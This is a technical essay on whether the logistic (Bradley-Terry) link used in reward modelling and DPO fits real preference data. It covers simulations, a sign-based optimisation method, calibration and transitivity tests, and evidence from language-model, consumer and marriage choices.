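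The researchers generated all these labels with a logistic link and varied only its steepness, so that between 5 and 38 per cent of labels were wrong. Changing the steepness only changes the scale, so the Bradley-Terry model had the correct link in every run and lost to the classifier for some other reason. A Bradley-Terry model's poor performance on real data is therefore only weak evidence that its link is wrong.

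In the same experiments, asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts produced better reward models than the usual comparisons within a prompt. The benefit was largest when the two responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, because comparisons across prompts then had larger quality gaps and fewer wrong labels. With a non-logistic link, there could be a trade-off, because assuming the wrong link shape distorts larger gaps more. The experiments can't show how much harm that distortion would do.

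### Using only the direction of a preference

*Sign-SZPO* offers a remedy that never estimates the size of a reward gap. It repeats four steps:

1. Make a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. Generate behaviour from the old policy and the changed one.
3. Ask annotators which they prefer, and take a majority vote.
4. Move the parameters towards the change if it won, and away from it if it lost.

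Over many steps, these moves tend to follow the direction in which the true reward rises. The method needs only an increasing, symmetric and reasonably smooth link. The paper proves that the method approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the policy.

The tests used two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Artificial annotators followed either a logistic link or a linear one, in which the probability of preferring the better run rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. The table shows the average final reward over 50 runs.

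| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-based method | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Similar method that assumes a logistic link | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Explicit reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

The most useful comparison is between the first two rows, whose methods make the same kind of random changes. The first, sign-based method estimates only the direction of the improvement, while the second uses the logistic curve to estimate its size as well. The second method did slightly better when the link was logistic. Under the linear link, it lost 22 per cent of its reward on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent on Hopper, while the sign-based method lost 3 and 2 per cent.

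The second method still gets the direction right, so a lower learning rate might undo much of the damage, though training would be slower.

The evolution strategy assumes no link, because it keeps whichever policy the annotators prefer. It still lost 22 per cent on Hopper when the link changed, though it gained on HalfCheetah. A different link changes how informative each comparison is, which affects even methods that assume no link, so a decline is not always due to a wrong assumption.

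The explicit reward model is the closest to standard practice, but its results are uninformative because it did very badly even with the right link, and on Hopper its score hardly changed when the link was changed. The paper partly attributes the model's failure to the wrong link, but the scores don't support that.

None of the experiments covered so far fits an explicit reward model to labels from a non-logistic link. Kallus generated labels with a non-logistic link but trained policies with DPO, while the classifier study trained explicit reward models on logistic labels. A proper counterpart to the matching simulations would fit an explicit reward model to labels from several links, keep doubling the number of comparisons until the error levelled off, and report errors in order, scale and relative gaps separately.

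The sign-based method would also be hard to use for a large language model. It needs new comparisons after every change to the policy, whereas DPO can learn from an existing dataset. The upper bound on its error grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and halving annotator noise's contribution to that bound takes 16 times as many comparisons per step.

Majority votes can also favour the policy that is worse on average. Suppose one policy always produces responses worth 1, while another produces responses worth 0 with probability 60 per cent and 5 with probability 40 per cent. The second has the higher mean, 2, but careful annotators who compare one response from each will prefer the first policy 60 per cent of the time. The paper's solution is to have annotators compare batches. With 25 responses from each policy, the second would nearly always have the higher average, but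 few people could judge 50 responses at once.

### A policy that cannot express the right ranking

DPO can also fail when its link is correct. In the earlier example from Gopalan and colleagues, three responses were worth 1, 2 and 0, but the policy could only give them rewards of $\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and 0. A policy class that is too small can look much like a wrong link, because in both cases the result depends on which pairs annotators compare.

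Freeing the link doesn't help here, because no increasing link can reconcile the win rates with the policy's rewards. If $\alpha$ is positive, the first response has a positive implied lead over the second, even though the second wins 73 per cent of the time. If $\alpha$ is negative, the second response's implied lead over the first is twice its lead over the third, so an increasing link would require the second to beat the first more often than it beats the third. But it beats the first 73 per cent of the time and the third 88 per cent.

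Kallus's guarantees assume that the policy class contains the best policy for the given KL budget. His synthetic test satisfies this assumption because the trained networks had the same structure as the network that generated the rewards, so DPO's growing disadvantage in that test can't be due to too small a policy class.

There is no such assurance for the language-model test, because it trained only a small set of added parameters, using a common method called LoRA, and these may not have been able to express the best policy. The runs with no shift are a partial check. All the methods did about equally well in them, so an overly small policy class could explain the later difference only if it did more damage to DPO as the link changed. This is possible, since a rigid policy has to compromise between pairs and the link affects how it does so.

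A developer could test for the two problems separately. If training more of the network's parameters fixes the ranking on new comparisons, the policy class was probably too small. If a flexible link improves the fit but training more parameters doesn't, the logistic curve is the more likely cause. If neither helps, the comparisons may have no common link, which would violate an assumption behind all three of Kallus's methods.

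## Evidence from real choices on whether the logit form fits

Real choices depart from the logit assumption, but researchers have mostly measured departures from independent and equally spread errors, not the exact shape of the curve. Language models' choices often fit no common link function. People's tastes in films and food are correlated, though allowing for this barely improves predictions. In marriage data, the spread of the errors seems to change with age. None of these studies estimates the link function for people comparing chatbot responses, so the size of the bias in real reward models remains uncertain.

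Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry form as an approximation that often works well. We can test how good it is by checking its calibration, whether log-odds are additive, and how often preferences form cycles.

### Calibration

A reward model is well calibrated if the higher-scoring response wins as often as the logistic curve predicts for each score gap. Suppose that in 1,000 held-out pairs, one response scores about 1 point higher than the other. Annotators should prefer the higher-scoring response in about 731 of them. If they prefer it in only 650, the model is overconfident on these pairs, and a gap of about 0.62 would match their choices better.

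Bai and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with human labels in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning people preferred the higher-scoring response a little more often than the scores implied.

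This is encouraging about the predictions but is little evidence about the logit assumption, because training fits the gaps to the win rates. In the first example with normal errors, the fitted scores are perfectly calibrated, yet the largest gap is about four times the smallest when it should be three times. Poor calibration doesn't prove that the link is wrong either, because overfitting can also make gaps too large.

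*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench2, a benchmark in which each prompt has four candidate responses and a label for the correct one. If one response scores 2 and the others score 0, the model gives it a 71 per cent chance of being correct. The model is calibrated if such responses are correct 71 per cent of the time. This test is useful for a developer who cares about correctness, but it doesn't show whether rewards predict human votes, because people sometimes prefer a persuasive wrong answer. The paper also plots only the ten best-calibrated models, so the plot doesn't show how well calibrated a typical reward model is.

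Good calibration overall can hide large errors on particular prompts. Suppose a model gives the better response a lead of 1 on every prompt. That response wins 88.1 per cent of the time on coding prompts and 58.1 per cent of the time on equally common essay prompts. The average is 73.1 per cent, which is what the logit form predicts for a lead of 1, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. But the log-odds are 2 on the coding prompts and 0.33 on the essay prompts, a sixfold difference that is absent from the scores. Checking calibration separately for each kind of prompt would reveal the problem.

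Disagreement between annotators is harder to detect, because the scores can fit the pooled votes perfectly even if no individual annotator chooses with the fitted probabilities. To detect it, a developer would again need to know who made each comparison.

### Whether log-odds add up

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. If A beats B 73.1 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, each pair has log-odds of 1, so A should beat C with log-odds of 2, or 88.1 per cent of the time. Other link functions give a different win rate for A against C from the same two results.

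| Link | Predicted win rate of A over C | Judgements of each pair needed to reject Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 88.1% | – |
| Normal errors | 89.1% | about 16,000 |
| Kallus's mixture with a shift of 1 | 98.8% | about 130 |

The last column gives the number of judgements needed for an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the Bradley-Terry model at the 5 per cent level. A developer could hardly detect normal errors with gaps of this size, but such errors do little harm. The developer could detect a link as badly shaped as Kallus's mixture with a modest number of repeated judgements.

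Researchers have developed formal versions of this test for larger sets of items. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) tests whether data fit the Bradley-Terry model, and *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) does the same for any link the analyst specifies in advance. How small a departure such a test can detect depends on which pairs people compare, and no test can reject the Bradley-Terry model if the comparisons form a chain without loops.

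A rejection doesn't show that a different common link would fit, because hidden differences like those in Xing's example can also stop log-odds from adding up.

### Cycles and the noise benchmark

In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Noisy choices inevitably produce some cycles. If three people each judge one of the three pairs by flipping a coin, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so we would expect 25 per cent of triples to form a cycle. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with score gaps of 1, 1 and 2, we would still expect about 13 per cent. Finding cycles in 13 per cent of such triples would therefore be no evidence against the model.

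Repeated judgements make the test sharper. Under a common link, noise averages out as the number of judgements grows, so cycles among majorities disappear. If 25 people judged each pair in this example, the chance that the three majorities formed a cycle would be less than one in 10,000.

A stricter test uses the size of the win rates. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates. Fang and colleagues call this strong stochastic transitivity and note that researchers have questioned whether it holds everywhere. It must hold if the same increasing link function applies to every pair, so a violation rules out probit as well as logit. Xing's example has no cycle, but B beats C 88 per cent of the time and A beats C only 60 per cent of the time, which is 28 percentage points too low for any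 such link.

### What one label per pair can support

Developers can check calibration even with one label per pair by grouping pairs with similar score gaps. The other two tests need at least three responses to the same prompt, with annotators comparing all three pairs.

With only one label for each of those pairs, a developer could run a weak test by counting cycles over many prompts and comparing the total with the number the fitted model predicts. But the developer couldn't tell which triples violate the model, because a single label gives no usable estimate of a pair's log-odds. Even with more labels for the same pairs, the developer couldn't learn how the errors are correlated, as the earlier non-identification theorem implies.

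A small, separate test set would be enough to look for large departures from the logit form. Judging each pair in a triple 130 times takes 390 labels, which is few compared with a training dataset. The developer would need many triples, covering different kinds of prompt, to draw a general conclusion.

### Language models that fit no common link

Repeated judgements are much easier to collect from language models than from people, because researchers can question a model as often as they like. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment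 on such dilemmas.

Each model compared every pair many times, with four prompt wordings and both orders of presentation. The researchers measured how far win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. To estimate how much of this shortfall was noise, they fitted an increasing curve to the win rates without otherwise assuming its shape and simulated 1,000 datasets from it.

The shortfall exceeded the simulated noise in nearly every case. It remained significant with the wording and order fixed, so position bias can't explain it. The table summarises the excess shortfall in those stricter tests, in percentage points.

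| Task | Smallest excess among the models | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 2.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Isotope half-lives (six models) | 1.9 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| Jokes | 1.1 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| City populations | 0.02 | 1.7 | 6.3 |

These are averages over all triples, so some individual violations are much larger. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

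The smallest excesses, of a point or so, are less convincing because they could come from how the simulation approximates the reward gap. It uses the difference between two items' average win rates, which works well only if the items' scores are fairly close. The results for moral dilemmas are harder to dismiss.

Chawla and colleagues think that each model's choices mix several consistent orderings. In their statistical model, each comparison uses one ordering drawn at random, and some choices are coin flips. With up to five orderings, it predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives. They also tried a single ordering with coin flips, which amounts to a Bradley-Terry model with random labels mixed into the link. The advantage over that alternative suggests that changing the shape of the link isn't enough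 to fit these choices.

The mixture can also reveal specific confusions. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two orderings that together made up 41 per cent of its choices. It ranked Denver 41st in the most common ordering. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8 per cent violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7 per cent overall.

But several orderings can't be the whole explanation. The fitted mixture had only one ordering for OLMo 3 7B's choices about half-lives, even though the excess shortfall there was 7.7 points. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas, it had the equivalent of 4.9 orderings, close to the maximum of five, and in simulations the method recovered five orderings less reliably than four. Correlated errors could produce similar violations, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such errors from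 several orderings.

They also fitted the mixture to human votes on the moral dilemmas. About 59 per cent of the votes followed an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, 26 per cent followed one that protects high-status people such as doctors and executives, and the remaining 15 per cent followed a third. The result supports the concern about pooling votes from people who want different things, but it doesn't measure how much the disagreement would distort a reward.

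### Fewer cycles than Bradley-Terry predicts

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral which of two films they preferred, using 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model. Between 3.8 and 12.7 per cent of triples were cycles, depending on the model, compared with 16.1 to 19.9 per cent in simulations from the fitted Bradley-Terry models.

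The films' Bradley-Terry scores also correctly predicted 69 to 83 per cent of held-out choices. This was 82 to 90 per cent of the best accuracy possible given how consistently each model answered. Jee and Shaw conclude that the Bradley-Terry model is a conservative approximation, because the real choices are more coherent than it assumes.

The two studies use different benchmarks for noise. The film study set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, and models gave the same answer 96 to 100 per cent of the time when asked again. The Bradley-Terry simulation draws new noise for each comparison, which creates many cycles. The fitting method also adds small artificial win counts to keep the scores finite, which probably makes the simulated choices even noisier.

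If a model nearly always repeats its answers, asking again won't remove its cycles. A common link can't produce stable cycles, so even 3.8 per cent is some evidence against a single ordering. Part of that figure may come from position bias, because the study randomised the order of each pair. The film results therefore give no strong reason to doubt the results from moral dilemmas and jokes, but they do show that a chooser can be much less noisy than the Bradley-Terry model implies and still not follow one ranking exactly.

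The rankings also depended on the wording of the question. Rankings from questions about which film a model preferred, liked more or found closer to its taste correlated at about 0.85 with each other, but only at about 0.3 with rankings from a question about which film to recommend to a general audience. A dataset that mixed the two kinds of question would have no common link, even if the answers to each kind followed a Bradley-Terry model exactly.

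The study chose its pairs adaptively, matching films with similar scores and comparing those near the top more often. Average correlations between rankings from five runs were 0.83 to 0.93, so sampling noise was modest. But every run used the same rule for choosing pairs, so this agreement doesn't rule out a distortion caused by the rule.

### Correlated tastes in sushi, jokes and films

Human data give clearer evidence that errors are correlated than that the correlation matters for prediction. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested their correlated probit model on people's rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes and films, using the same prediction task as in their simulations. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with ranges where they tested several versions of a dataset.

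| Dataset | Logit | Probit trained on pairs | Probit trained on best-of-three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, everyone ranked every option | 66 | 65 | 68 |
| Sushi, people ranked only some options | 65–67 | 64–66 | 65–67 |
| Jokes | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| MovieLens films | 57–62 | 55–60 | 57–61 |
| Netflix films | 59–62 | 56–59 | 59–62 |

The correlated model trained on best-of-three choices gained about 2 points over logit on the complete sushi rankings and almost nothing elsewhere. It beat the probit model trained on pairs by more, between 1 and 5 points. The pairwise probit model did worse than logit on every dataset, which fits the theory that pairs don't contain enough information about correlations. A developer who replaced logit with a correlated model but kept collecting pairs might therefore make predictions worse.

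Errors can be far from independent even when the gains are this small. The estimated correlation between people's tastes for *Spider-Man* and *Spider-Man 2* was 0.56, and between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor* it was −0.41. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gains to strong average preferences, since an option that most people like is usually a good guess for any one person. Accuracy also measures only whether the predicted order is right, so it misses errors in the size of the gaps between options.

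The correlations mattered more when the researchers used the models to design a sushi menu. Under every model, the one-item menu was fatty tuna. Under logit, the two-item menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. The correlated model trained on best-of-three choices replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate. More people then found their favourite on the menu.

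### Marriage data with other error distributions

Marriage data also suggest that unequal spread matters more than correlation. Besides the two changes to the errors described earlier, Galichon and Salanié tried two simpler ones on the same sample of 224,068 observations. The table shows how much each of the four changes improved the log-likelihood.

| Change to the errors | Extra parameters | Gain in log-likelihood |
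|---|---|---|
| Men and women have different spreads | 1 | almost none |
| Spread differs by sex and changes with men's age | 2 | 37.5 |
| Errors for all possible partners are correlated | 2 | almost none |
| Errors for partners of similar ages are correlated | 4 | 0.5 |

Their selection criterion requires a gain of about 6.2 for each extra parameter, and only the second change met it. In the nested model that allowed correlation among all possible partners, the estimated correlation was at its limit of zero for men and was weak for women.

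The better-fitting model changes how couples appear to share the surplus. If equal proportions of 28-year-old men and women stay single, ordinary logit gives each partner in a couple of that age half of the surplus. In the model with unequal spreads, men's errors at that age have a spread of 1 and women's 0.47, so the man's share is $1/(1+0.47)$, or 68 per cent. Galichon and Salanié therefore advise caution about Choo and Siow's estimates of how legal abortion affected men's and women's gains from marriage.

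The direction of the age effect is clearer than its size. The main text reports that the spread of men's errors rises from 0.19 at age 16 to 5.29 at age 40. The coefficient in the appendix implies a smaller rise, from about 0.45 to 2.2, if age is on the same scale there as in the rest of the model. Close to 80 per cent of marriages took place before either partner was 30, so the data provide little evidence about the oldest men.

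Where the alternatives failed to improve the fit, these comparisons can't show that logit is right. The chosen surplus already had 30 coefficients, and a specification test showed no sign that it needed more, so there was little left for a different error distribution to explain. The result also covers only marriage by age, in one period and one group of US states. Types that combine education, region and income might show stronger correlations.
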